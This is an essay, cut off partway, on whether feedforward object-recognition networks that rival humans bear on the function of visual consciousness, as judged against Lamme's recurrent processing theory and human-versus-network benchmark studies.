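# Feedforward Object Recognition and the Function of Visual Consciousness

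## Recurrent processing theory and the argument from feedforward recognition

According to recurrent processing theory, a person has the experience of seeing something when later visual areas in the brain send signals back to earlier ones. The theory holds that the first one-way pass of signals through the brain is unconscious, however much information it extracts. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, has developed the theory over more than two decades.

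Some artificial networks in which signals only travel forwards can name the objects in photographs about as accurately as people do. If Lamme's recurrent processing theory is right, they do so without experiencing anything. This seems to bear on the old question of what visual experience is for. But even if a system can tell a dog from a teapot without experience, the theory does not show that experience contributes nothing to telling them apart, still less that it contributes nothing at all.

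### One image in the visual cortex

In feedforward processing, signals pass through successive stages from input to output and never return to an earlier stage. In recurrent processing, signals also travel back to earlier stages, or sideways within a stage, which changes the activity there over time. The brain does both, with recurrent processing starting shortly after feedforward processing.

Most of the precise timings come from monkeys. When a picture appears, signals travel from the retina through a relay in the middle of the brain to primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head, where the first responses come after about 40 milliseconds. A V1 neuron responds only to what falls within a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field, which is typically about one degree across (roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). Within that patch it responds best to a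 local feature, such as a line tilted to the left. V1 activates further areas, which activate others, as far as the temporal lobe, where some neurons respond to complex shapes or to faces. Neurons at each step become selective by combining the outputs of neurons at the step before.

This first pass is the feedforward sweep. Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, analysed how long neurons in different areas take to respond and concluded that activity spreads very quickly to many visual areas. It reaches the temporal lobe in about a tenth of a second.

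By then V1 is already receiving signals back from the areas it has just activated, and its neurons are exchanging signals with their neighbours. So the same neuron can carry different information at different moments. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* contains a simplified timetable for a monkey looking at a textured square on a textured background. At about 40 milliseconds, V1 neurons are selective for the tilt of lines. At about 80 milliseconds they respond to the boundaries of the square, and at about 120 they respond differently to the square as a whole than to the background.

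### The figure-ground recordings

Much of Lamme's evidence comes from variations on one picture. A square patch of short line segments, all tilted one way, lies on a background of segments tilted the other way. The square is no brighter than its surroundings and has no outline. People still see a square because vision groups the similar segments into one surface and separates it from the background. Psychologists call this kind of grouping and separation perceptual organisation.

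A V1 neuron whose receptive field lies well inside the square receives only a few tilted lines. The experimenter can make those same lines part of the background without changing the neuron's input. *The Crack of Dawn* (Lamme, 2015) reports that for about 100 milliseconds the neuron responds identically in both cases, as it would if it registered only its own patch. After that, it responds more strongly when the lines belong to the figure. This late difference, called the figure-ground signal, depends on how the whole scene looks. When experimenters used depth cues to make a floating square look like a background seen through a frame, the signal changed accordingly.

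Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, tested whether the figure-ground signal requires the animal to be conscious. They recorded through electrodes implanted in V1 while awake monkeys held their gaze on a fixed point and viewed figures that differed from the background in the tilt or motion of their elements. They then repeated the recordings under anaesthesia, which suppressed the figure-ground signal but did not affect the neurons' tuning to local features.

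Anaesthesia affects much more than vision, so cases in which an alert animal fails to see something are more informative. Backward masking can produce such cases: a second image follows a brief first one so closely that the first is hard or impossible to see. In *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1*, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (2002) showed monkeys a textured square to the left or right of the point they were fixating, followed by a mask of randomly placed textured squares. The monkeys indicated the target's position with an eye movement. When the mask began up to about 50 milliseconds after the target, they were guessing. At longer intervals, their performance rose quickly to its ceiling. The figure-ground signal was likewise absent at intervals up to 50 milliseconds and increasingly present at longer ones. However, V1 neurons still responded strongly to the tilt of the texture's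 lines even when the monkeys could not find the square.

A mask is an extra stimulus, and it might disturb V1 in ways unrelated to seeing. *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme, 2001) reports an experiment without a mask. Monkeys were trained to look towards a textured figure if one appeared and otherwise to keep their gaze still. They kept still on the 20% of trials that had no figure, but also on about 8% of the trials that had one, as if they had missed it. On those missed trials, the early response in V1 was intact, but the figure-ground signal, which begins after 100 milliseconds, was absent. The image was the same whether the monkeys detected the figure or missed it, so the image cannot explain the difference.

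A miss may not mean that the monkey saw nothing, since a monkey that keeps its eyes still might have seen the figure and failed to act. Supèr and colleagues place the late activity between the purely sensory stages and the stages of decision and movement. This counts against the idea that the signal is merely preparation for the eye movement, but it does not directly show that the monkey had no experience of the figure when it missed.

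The pattern is similar in people, who can say what they saw. In *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex*, Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2007) recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Early activity in visual areas beyond V1 appeared for both seen and unseen stimuli, even when subjects were guessing. Masked stimuli did not produce the later signals that researchers associate with feedback.

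These findings matter to the theory only if the late signal is more than slow feedforward activity. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that Lamme describes in the 2015 chapter. He and his colleagues surgically removed a belt of higher visual areas surrounding V1 and V2. Afterwards, V1 neurons still responded more strongly at the edge of the square, but their enhanced response to its interior was gone. The interior signal therefore depends on feedback from higher areas, while the edge signal can arise from sideways connections within V1 or from exchanges with V2. Experiments that cooled or chemically silenced single areas gave mixed results, and some contextual effects in V1 appear too early to fit the same explanation.

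The figure-ground signal is robust. *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds* (2026) reports recordings from three monkeys, at 111 sites in V1 and 75 in V4 (a later area). Activity was stronger for figures even though the animals' task was to compare contrasts and the figure was irrelevant to it. The evidence from anaesthesia that links this signal to consciousness is weaker than the evidence from masking and missed figures. The 1998 experiment used isoflurane, and *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* cites work in rodents in which that drug affected forward and backward connections differently, so isoflurane may have weakened feedback and abolished consciousness by separate routes. At least one V1 signal that accompanies perception also persists in unconscious animals. In *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*,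 Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) flashed a new image to one eye of a macaque, which makes an awake animal stop seeing the image shown to the other eye. They found a small effect of this suppression in V1 in both awake and anaesthetised animals.

### The theory and its four stages

In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme (2020) arranges findings like these into four stages of vision. Each stage corresponds to a degree of visibility, and Lamme asks which visual operations still take place at each one.

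| Stage | When it occurs | What the visual system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully invisible | Anaesthesia, or masking so strong that subjects can only guess whether a stimulus was there | Extracts local features and assigns categories |
| 2. Subjectively invisible | Weaker masking, or blindsight: subjects do better than guessing but report seeing nothing | Also lets features influence one another to some extent, as in illusions of brightness or contour (results are mixed) |
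| 3. Unattended | The stimulus is easy to see, but attention is elsewhere | Also groups features into objects and separates figure from ground |
| 4. Visible and attended | Ordinary seeing, followed by a report | Adds no visual operation; memory, decision and report now have access to the result |

Patients with blindsight, in the second row, have damage to V1 and respond better than chance to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. Experimenters separate the first two stages using d-prime, a measure of sensitivity that is zero when a subject's answers carry no information about whether the stimulus was present. Lamme notes that masking experiments do not often reach a true zero, so much of what researchers describe as unconscious vision belongs in stage 2.

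Surprisingly, stage 1 includes "categories". Lamme holds that whatever the visual system does through hardwired forward connections, it does regardless of consciousness, and this includes the responses of temporal-lobe neurons to faces. He cites a 2012 experiment in which Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues showed each eye a face made of textured lines, with the tilts arranged so that the face vanished when the brain combined the two images. A region of the temporal lobe that responds to faces distinguished faces from other patterns as well when subjects could not see the faces as when they could. But this region interacted strongly in both directions with earlier areas only when the faces were visible. Lamme concludes that a signal meaning "face" is very different from seeing a face, in which colour, shape, depth and motion all belong to one object.

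According to recurrent processing theory, the feedforward sweep extracts features and categories, while recurrent connections among visual areas carry out perceptual organisation. It holds that visual experience consists in the recurrent processing and is absent during the sweep. The theory therefore claims that recurrence is necessary for visual experience and that recurrence of the right kind is sufficient for it. The recurrence has to be of the right kind because some short-range interaction between neighbouring V1 neurons survives anaesthesia. The argument about artificial networks uses only the claim that recurrence is necessary.

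### Experience without report

In the table, Lamme counts vision as conscious from stage 3 onward, which means that a person can experience something and be unable to report it. He explains this using the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if it is experienced, meaning there is something it is like to be in it. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the rational control of action. The two usually occur together, but Lamme thinks that stage 3 has phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness.

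Lamme's reasoning starts from a difference between masking and inattention. In a masking experiment, the subject looks at the right spot with full attention, ready to press a button. Lamme argues in his 2015 chapter that nothing could stop such a person from reporting an experience if there had been one, so the lack of a report is good evidence that there was no experience. By contrast, someone who fails to notice a gorilla walking through a ball game was attending to something else, and that alone might explain the lack of a report.

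Neural evidence supports the same conclusion. In a 2017 experiment that Lamme cites, Fahrenfort and colleagues used the Kanizsa figure, in which three notched discs create an illusory triangle. Masking abolished the brain signals specific to the triangle, but those signals remained when subjects missed the figure because they were still occupied with an earlier target. So inattention seems to let visual processing finish and to block only what comes after it.

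Supporters of rival theories dispute this. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious only when the brain broadcasts its content to the systems for memory, reasoning and report. Ian Phillips, in *The Methodological Puzzle*, describes the disagreement as one about information that could enter the workspace if the person attended to it. Block and Lamme, unlike workspace theorists, allow that such information may already be conscious. Higher-order theories instead require a further representation of the visual state. Lamme (2018), in *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, frames the issue as whether visual consciousness is seeing or knowing that you see. He concedes in the 2020 paper that the debate has reached an apparent stalemate. The reason is that an experiment that asks subjects what they experienced also measures access. Where stage 3 is placed matters less for feedforward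 networks, because their processing resembles the sweep, which belongs to stage 1 and which Lamme counts as unconscious wherever the later boundary falls.

### The argument in five steps

From the theory and the performance of the networks, one can argue as follows.

1. Some feedforward networks recognise objects in photographs as well as people do.
2. Without recurrent processing there is no visual experience.
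3. So recognising objects at that level does not require visual experience.
4. So recognising objects is not what visual experience is for.
5. So visual experience may have no function.

Step 1 can be measured, and the result depends a good deal on which photographs the test contains. Step 2 is the theory, which here must apply beyond the monkeys and people Lamme discusses. It covers a computer program only if recurrence is necessary for experience in any system. Lamme is cautious about what the method can show even in brains. Researchers mostly find a correlation between experience and some neural process, and he says that necessity and sufficiency are hard to establish in practice. The recordings described above are compatible with the view that recurrence is only how primates come to have visual experience, although the general form of the theory excludes that view.

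Step 3 follows from the two premises, provided that "recognise" means the same in steps 1 and 3. A single system that performs a task without experience is enough to show that the task does not require experience. A feedforward recogniser assigns an image to a category, and step 3 is about this task. A person who recognises a teapot also assigns it to a category, but normally sees where the teapot ends and the table begins as well.

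Step 4 does not follow from step 3 without a further premise, roughly that if some system can do a job without experience, then that job is not the function of experience. This is false as a general rule about functions. A heart-lung machine can circulate blood during surgery without the heart, but the heart's function is still to pump blood. Step 3 rules out only the most demanding sense of "function", in which experience would have to be indispensable to the task.

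A better premise for step 4 would be that human recognition is already finished when experience begins, because experience would then come too late to help with it. Lamme's description of stage 1 comes close to this premise. But the support would then come from the order of events in the cortex, and the artificial networks would add nothing to the argument. The premise is also uncertain. Some temporal-lobe neurons distinguish faces from other patterns during the feedforward sweep, but this does not show that the sweep is enough to determine what a person is looking at in every case, including the difficult ones.

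Step 5 generalises from one capacity to all of them. Besides recognising objects, people use vision to pick figures out of clutter, learn to see new things, reach for cups, and think about what is in front of them. Reaching step 5 would require showing for each such capacity what steps 1 to 4 were supposed to show for recognition. The conclusion is only that experience may have no function, but that was always possible, and a result about object recognition does little to make it more likely. Lamme does not draw this conclusion himself, and suggests that conscious vision may help with relatively new visual problems and with visual learning.

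### The same argument in reverse

Some people will not believe step 3, because they think nothing could recognise objects as well as a person does without having visual experience. They can accept step 1 and argue that, since the networks recognise objects at the human level, the networks have visual experience. Because the networks contain no recurrence, it would follow that experience does not need recurrence and that recurrent processing theory is false.

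This argument is as valid as the original. Both rely on the fact that three claims cannot all be true: that one-way networks recognise objects as well as people do, that recognition at that level requires experience, and that experience requires recurrence. The networks' performance is evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't help us decide which of the other two to reject.

Other evidence somewhat favours the original argument over its reverse. The main reason for thinking that recognition requires experience is that the two occur together in daily life, but they would do so anyway if, in a healthy brain, recurrent processing followed almost every feedforward sweep within a fraction of a second. When experimenters interrupt this sequence with a mask, or cancel a face by showing different versions of it to the two eyes, the reported experience disappears while responses specific to features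 or categories persist. This does not settle the matter, because someone who runs the argument backwards can reply that a selective response in one brain region is not yet recognition by the person.

One can also keep both the theory and the intuition by denying step 1 and holding that the networks merely label images, while true recognition consists partly of experience. This is consistent, but it makes the link between recognition and experience true by definition. One can then restate the argument with "labelling" in place of "recognising", and the question of what experience adds to labelling remains open.

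The reversal is possible because nobody has observed that a feedforward recogniser lacks experience. In masking experiments, subjects report seeing nothing on some trials and seeing something on others. A recogniser outputs a category, and there is no second kind of trial to compare it with. The claim that it experiences nothing is a deduction from step 2. It would therefore be circular to cite these networks as evidence for the theory on the ground that they recognise objects unconsciously, as Lamme would expect. The theory would also have implied that they were unconscious if they had recognised objects badly, so their accuracy does not support step 2.

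The accuracy of feedforward networks supports a different part of Lamme's view, the claim that forward connections alone can extract categories from an image. Before such networks worked, it was reasonable to doubt that a single pass could do this with photographs of ordinary scenes. That doubt weakens as the networks match people more closely. But the claim is about computation, so someone who believes that the feedforward sweep is itself conscious can accept it without giving up that belief.

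## How well feedforward networks recognise objects

Step 1 of the argument is that some feedforward networks recognise objects in photographs as well as people do. The result of this comparison depends on which photographs are used and how long people may look at them.

### A single pass

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A feedforward recogniser converts these numbers into a score for every category on a fixed list and picks the category with the highest score. Most recognisers are convolutional networks or vision transformers.

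A convolutional network compares each part of the image with small patterns called filters. Suppose a filter is a three-by-three grid with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The network lays it over nine neighbouring pixels, multiplies the brightness of each pixel by the number on top of it, and adds up the results. If all nine pixels have brightness 1, the total is 0. If the left and middle columns are dark (0) and the right column is bright (1), the total is 3, so this filter responds to vertical edges. The network repeats the sum at every position to produce a map of the vertical edges in the image, and does the same with many other filters. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers respond to more complex shapes.

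The numbers in the filters are random when training begins. After each batch of labelled photographs, an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. It works from the output back to the first layer, so training involves signals that run backwards. But the numbers stay fixed once training ends, and the network then recognises a new photograph in one forward pass. AlexNet, the network that made this approach famous in 2012, has five convolutional layers, then three layers that combine information from the whole image, and about 60 million adjustable numbers (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*).

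A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network converts these into a new list of numbers, called a token, which also encodes the patch's position in the image.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in a common version). In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different patches. The network computes three further lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. The better the query of patch *i* matches the key of patch *j*, the more weight the value of patch *j* gets in updating patch *i*:

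$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{196} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of patch *i*, $k_j$ is the key of patch *j*, and *d* is the length of these lists. The denominator makes the 196 weights for each patch add up to 1. The network adds the weighted sum of the values to token *i*, processes each token further on its own, and passes the results to the next layer. The token for a patch showing an ear can therefore take in information from a patch showing a snout on the other side of the picture. One round of attention involves 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights. After the last layer, the network computes its category scores, often from one extra token that belongs to no patch.

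Attention may look like the sideways signalling that counts as recurrent in the brain, but it does not revise earlier activity. The tokens that leave layer 4 depend on all the tokens that left layer 3, and nothing in layer 4 or beyond ever changes the tokens of layer 3. Each layer computes its output once. A vision transformer is therefore a feedforward network, even though it can combine information from opposite corners of the image in its very first layer. (Some deep feedforward networks do resemble a recurrent network unrolled into a longer chain, which matters for the question of what recurrence adds.)

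Chat models that accept images, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, write their answers one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next pass. Developers commonly build such systems by connecting a language model to a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into tokens, as *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes. The vision encoder may be a feedforward recogniser, but a chat model that describes a picture at length before naming the object in it is not. The classification is less clear when the whole answer is a single letter, because the model has fed back little or no output.

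### One person and 1,500 images

Claims of superhuman recognition go back to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. The standard task has 1,000 categories, of which 590 are kinds of object and most of the rest are animals, including 118 breeds of dog. The annual ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses, a measure called top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy counts only the best guess.

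In 2015, Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the competition, published an estimate of 5.1% for human top-5 error. The same year, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported a network with an error of 4.94% and claimed in their paper's title that it surpassed human-level performance.

Only two people took the human test, according to Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. One labelled 1,500 images and the other 258, and the 5.1% human error rate is the first person's alone. That person had practised on 500 images and could consult 13 examples of each category while working. The network's lead of 0.16 percentage points amounts to two or three images out of 1,500. If the same person had labelled another random 1,500, the error rate could easily have been a percentage point higher or lower.

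Networks soon passed this mark by a clearer margin. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (Van Dyck and Gruber, 2020) gives a top-5 error of 3.57% for ResNet, which won the competition later in 2015. Networks had therefore beaten this one person at this task, but it remained doubtful whether the task measured how well anybody recognises objects.

### Dog breeds and picket fences

Someone can see that a photograph shows a small brown terrier without knowing whether it is a Norfolk or a Norwich terrier, which ImageNet treats as separate categories. Confusing the two shows a lack of knowledge about dogs, not poor vision. A network trained on the standard ImageNet set has had about a thousand labelled photographs per category. But top-5 scoring can hide a network's failure to distinguish similar categories. ImageNet includes five kinds of turtle, so a network that cannot tell them apart can guess all five and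 be marked correct every time.

The labels also cause problems. Each image has one official label, but many images show several things. In one of Shankar and colleagues' examples, a wedding scene has a groom, a gown and a bow tie in the foreground, but the only answer counted as correct is the picket fence behind them. They found that 18.2% of the images in the validation set (the part that researchers use for testing) have more than one correct label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* that at least 6% of the labels in that set are wrong.

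These flaws can lower or raise a network's score. A network loses points for outputting "gown", but it may gain points for outputting "picket fence" if it has learned the habits of the people who labelled ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* provides some evidence of the second effect. It reports that the recent gains of classifiers were substantially smaller on newly collected labels than on the original ones.

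Shankar and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison. Three of the researchers reviewed every distinct answer that 72 networks had given for about 40,000 images and marked each one right or wrong, so an image could have several right answers. Five of the researchers then trained for about two months. They practised on the categories they found hard, wrote a guide to distinguishing similar ones, and got help with dog breeds from a dog-show judge. Each then labelled 2,000 images, half from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. They took a median of 26 seconds per image and about 36 hours for the whole job.

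| Percentage correct, counting any valid label | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person overall | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Weakest person overall | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Best network (2019) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |

On the original images, the best network's accuracy was within the human range, but the people's errors were concentrated among the animals. All five people misclassified the same ten images, which showed nine dogs and a monkey. All 72 networks misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which belonged to object categories, including a cup and a nail. Even the least accurate person classified objects more accurately than the best network. On ImageNetV2, every network's accuracy fell by between five and eight points, while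 each person's changed by no more than one point.

Three of the five labellers had already gone through the test images when they reviewed the networks' answers, which could have helped them. But they waited six months before training, and the other two labellers, who had never seen the images, also did better than the best network. Shankar and colleagues conclude that their labellers were 3 to 9 points better than the networks of early 2015, so the original claim of superhuman performance was premature. But the labellers were unusually well prepared and had a reference guide. Most people would do far worse at the full task, mainly because they don't know the categories.

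### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The networks in that comparison are now old. Accuracy on the benchmark rose steadily up to the early 2020s. *MAPS* (2026) lists top-1 accuracies of 56.5% for AlexNet, 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022. The strongest recent networks are mostly vision transformers trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

*Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision transformer that Meta trained on billions of captioned pictures from Facebook and Instagram. As signals move through its layers, the network discards image patches that receive little attention and never goes back to them, so it is still feedforward. Mishra and colleagues tested it with a linear probe, which means they froze the network and trained only a simple final layer to convert its output into ImageNet categories. Its top-1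 accuracy was 89.3%. A few networks do slightly better under other test procedures. For example, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) lists 90.1% for a version of EVA-02, another vision transformer.

Top-1 accuracy was already close to 90% in 2020, and progress on this measure has almost stopped. This is partly because some labels are wrong, so a network can identify an image correctly and still be marked wrong. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviews the mistakes that remain when researchers accept several labels per image. On that measure the best networks at the time reached about 97%, close to the score of Shankar and colleagues' best labeller, although the two tests used different sets of images. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers. But 40% of the mistakes were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so the networks' failures were not limited to confusing dog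 breeds and hopeless cases.

Networks still do worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet images, but the gap has narrowed. In 2019, even the best networks' top-1 accuracy was about 11 points lower on the new images. Meta's network scores 89.3% on the original images and 81.4% on the new ones, a gap of about 8 points.

ObjectNet, a harder test, consists of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes. Its designers controlled for biases in ordinary web photographs, such as an object appearing mostly against one kind of background. Meta's network scores 83.8% on it. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues include a network with 22 billion adjustable numbers, which scores slightly higher than Meta's on ImageNet (89.5%) but only 74.3% on ObjectNet, under a somewhat different procedure. So networks with nearly equal ImageNet scores can differ widely on less typical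 photographs.

A network's score also depends on how researchers obtain its answers. A zero-shot test involves no training on the test's categories. The network encodes the picture and each possible label separately, then picks the label whose encoding is most similar to the picture's (*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, 2026). In this kind of test, a version of the 22-billion-parameter network scores 87.6% on ObjectNet. Some of the errors in the linear-probe test may therefore come from the added final layer rather than from the network's processing of the image.

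### Distorted images

A network might do well on photographs mainly because it has trained on many similar ones. Researchers therefore also test networks on altered images, and for years people did much better than networks on these tests. Van Dyck and Gruber, for instance, asked 65 people to distinguish seven kinds of ape, monkey and lemur at their own pace. On swirled or tinted pictures, the median person got 73.8% right and the best of three networks got 52.4%. The networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all from 2015 or earlier.

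Li and colleagues got a different result with newer networks. They point out that blur and noise, the usual distortions, are common on the web, so networks trained on web images have already been exposed to them. They therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur there. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, another scatters small pieces of other images over it like stickers, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern. Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose among 16 categories, such as "dog" and "boat", which don't require knowing breeds. The same task was given to 58 vision networks.

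The best network, a version of EVA, got 67.5% right on average across the six distortions, and the average person got 47.0%. Taking the top human score for each distortion raises the human average to only 55.2%. Most of the network's lead comes from three of the distortions. On the checkerboard images, the best network got 98.6% and the best person 63.4%. On images covered with geometric shapes, the scores were 81.0% and 40.4%, and on those with stickers, 53.4% and 35.7%. On the other three distortions, the best network and the best person were within five points of each other.

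At the strongest setting, the stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the networks exploit the visible background. If a network infers a boat from a strip of water, it has assigned the right category, but it is doubtful that it has recognised the boat. The checkerboard result is harder to explain this way because that distortion leaves the whole object in view.

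Li and colleagues also compared which images people and networks got wrong, using a measure called error consistency. It is 1 if two observers fail on the same images and 0 if their errors overlap no more than chance predicts. Error consistency between people and networks was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45. The networks have become more accurate without their errors becoming much more like people's. Step 3 of the argument can still hold, because it requires only one system that does the task without experience, by any method. But the difference in errors is a reason not to infer from a network's success that human recognition is complete after the feedforward sweep.

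### How long people get to look

In one experiment, nineteen people had 2.5 seconds per image, which gave them time to move their eyes and think. Other experiments allowed only a glance. Kheradpisheh and colleagues showed people pictures of vehicles and animals for 25 milliseconds, followed by a mask intended to block feedback in the brain. A network with 18 layers did better than these people when the objects varied most in size, position and orientation. Comparisons like this can make a network look as good as humans even when it would do worse than people who had another second.

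In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured how much the extra time improves recognition. They took 4,771 photographs of household objects, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, and cropped each one around the object. Participants saw a photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled version of the photograph then replaced it for half a second as a mask, and the participants chose among 50 categories without a time limit. Each image received seven judgements at each duration from different people, about 200,000 judgements in all. Mayo and colleagues defined the minimum viewing time of an image as the shortest duration at which most participants recognised the object.

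Mayo and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of benchmark performance comes from images that are easy for people. This helps explain how a network can match people on average and still lag behind them on difficult images. For example, if nine images in ten are easy, a network that gets 97% of the easy images and 70% of the hard ones right will score 94% overall.

The networks' accuracy fell steeply as the minimum viewing time rose:

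| Percentage correct | ImageNet, 17 ms images | ImageNet, 10 s images | ObjectNet, 17 ms images | ObjectNet, 10 s images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 27.0 |
| ViT-L/16 (vision transformer) | 98.8 | 80.7 | 96.6 | 44.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 (trained partly on web images) | 96.9 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 57.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (trained on captioned web images) | 98.1 | 72.3 | 97.4 | 70.1 |

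Mayo and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people and 200 of the images. With 10 seconds to look, they were almost always right, even on the hardest images. None of the networks came close to that accuracy on the 10-second images.

The networks compare better with people who only glimpsed the pictures. By definition, most participants failed to recognise the 10-second images when they saw them for 250 milliseconds. CLIP recognised 70% or more of them in both collections. This comparison somewhat favours the networks, because Mayo and colleagues classed images as hard when people failed to recognise them, and some of those failures were due to chance or to online participants' inattention. Even so, there is no sign that the best networks do worse than people who only glimpse an image, and they seem to do better on hard images.

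What makes the hard images hard is unclear. Many have odd lighting or partly hidden objects, but Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing time and existing ratings of such properties. They did find that ResNet-50 needed more layers to reach a final answer on images that took people longer. The cropping removed most of the clutter and partly separated the object from its background, so the images lack one kind of difficulty.

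Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, studied one source of difficulty, the object's pose. They rendered computer models of 51 objects without a background, both upright and rotated into odd positions. Twenty-four people chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Half of them saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, with a flickering checkerboard as the mask. Everyone then saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took two seconds on average.

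| Percentage correct | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (chat model) | 100 | 97.7 |

With no time limit, people recognised objects equally well in unusual and upright poses. The accuracy of the five vision networks, which included convolutional networks and transformers, dropped by more than 30 points for unusual poses, to about the level of people who had 40 milliseconds.

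The choice of pictures made the networks look worse than they are. Ollikka and colleagues selected the poses using another network, EfficientNet, which had misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures. The five networks also did worse on those pictures, scoring 54.2% on them and 80.0% on the rest. EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random poses, and reweighting the scores to match that rate would put the networks' average at roughly 76%. This is above the score of people given 40 milliseconds but below that of people given 150. People with unlimited time were nearly perfect on both sets of pictures, so the selection does not explain their advantage over the networks.

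SigLIP is also a feedforward network. It encodes the picture and the labels separately and compares them, as in a zero-shot test. It came within five points of people who had 150 milliseconds, so the average of the other five networks understates how well a single pass can recognise objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people who had no time limit. It had to answer in one or two words, so it had few generated words to feed back into itself, and most of the computation may have taken place in a single pass. But Google has not published enough detail about the model to settle this. Other chat models did much worse, with GPT-4o at 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 62.5%.

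Although the five networks and the people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds had similar scores, they made different mistakes. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it. People were more likely to confuse a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people who see an object only briefly rely on its overall structure, while networks rely on its details.

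Extra viewing time can help people in several ways. Viewing times of 40 and 150 milliseconds are both too short for an eye movement, so the gain of almost 19 points between them in unusual poses must come from more processing of the same view. Ollikka and colleagues mention recurrent processing in the visual cortex, which the mask may interrupt, and a gradual accumulation of evidence. With two seconds or more, people can also reconsider their first impression and look at different parts of the object, and each new fixation starts another feedforward sweep. A person with unlimited time therefore gets many passes, while the network gets one. This makes the comparison uneven, but step 1 concerns how well people recognise objects, and in ordinary life they can usually look again.

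### What step 1 can claim

Feedforward networks clearly match people who see an image only briefly, and on hard images the best networks may do better. On typical photographs, they also come close to people with unlimited time, and the small remaining differences depend on how much the test rewards knowledge of dog breeds. On some artificially distorted images, they beat people who have 2.5 seconds. But on objects in unusual poses and the hardest photographs of household objects, people who could take their time did much better than every network clearly tested in a single pass. Those tests date from 2023 and 2024. The encoders of 2026 may have narrowed the gap, but their ObjectNet scores suggest that they have not closed it.

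The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise, that some feedforward networks categorise typical photographs about as accurately as people with unlimited time, and difficult photographs at least as accurately as people who see them only briefly. Step 3 must be weakened to the claim that, if recurrent processing theory is right, this much recognition does not require visual experience. The argument does not yet cover the difficult images that people recognise only when they can keep looking, and experience might help people recognise those.

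## What it means for consciousness to have a function

Step 4 of the argument is that recognising objects is not what visual experience is for. This does not follow merely because a network can recognise objects without experience. What does follow depends on what it means for experience to have a function. Biologists distinguish several meanings of "function" for simpler things, such as feathers.

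### Feathers and flight

In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) use feathers to separate these meanings. A necessary function of something is a task that no system could perform without it. Flight is not a necessary function of feathers, because bats, insects and helicopters fly without them.

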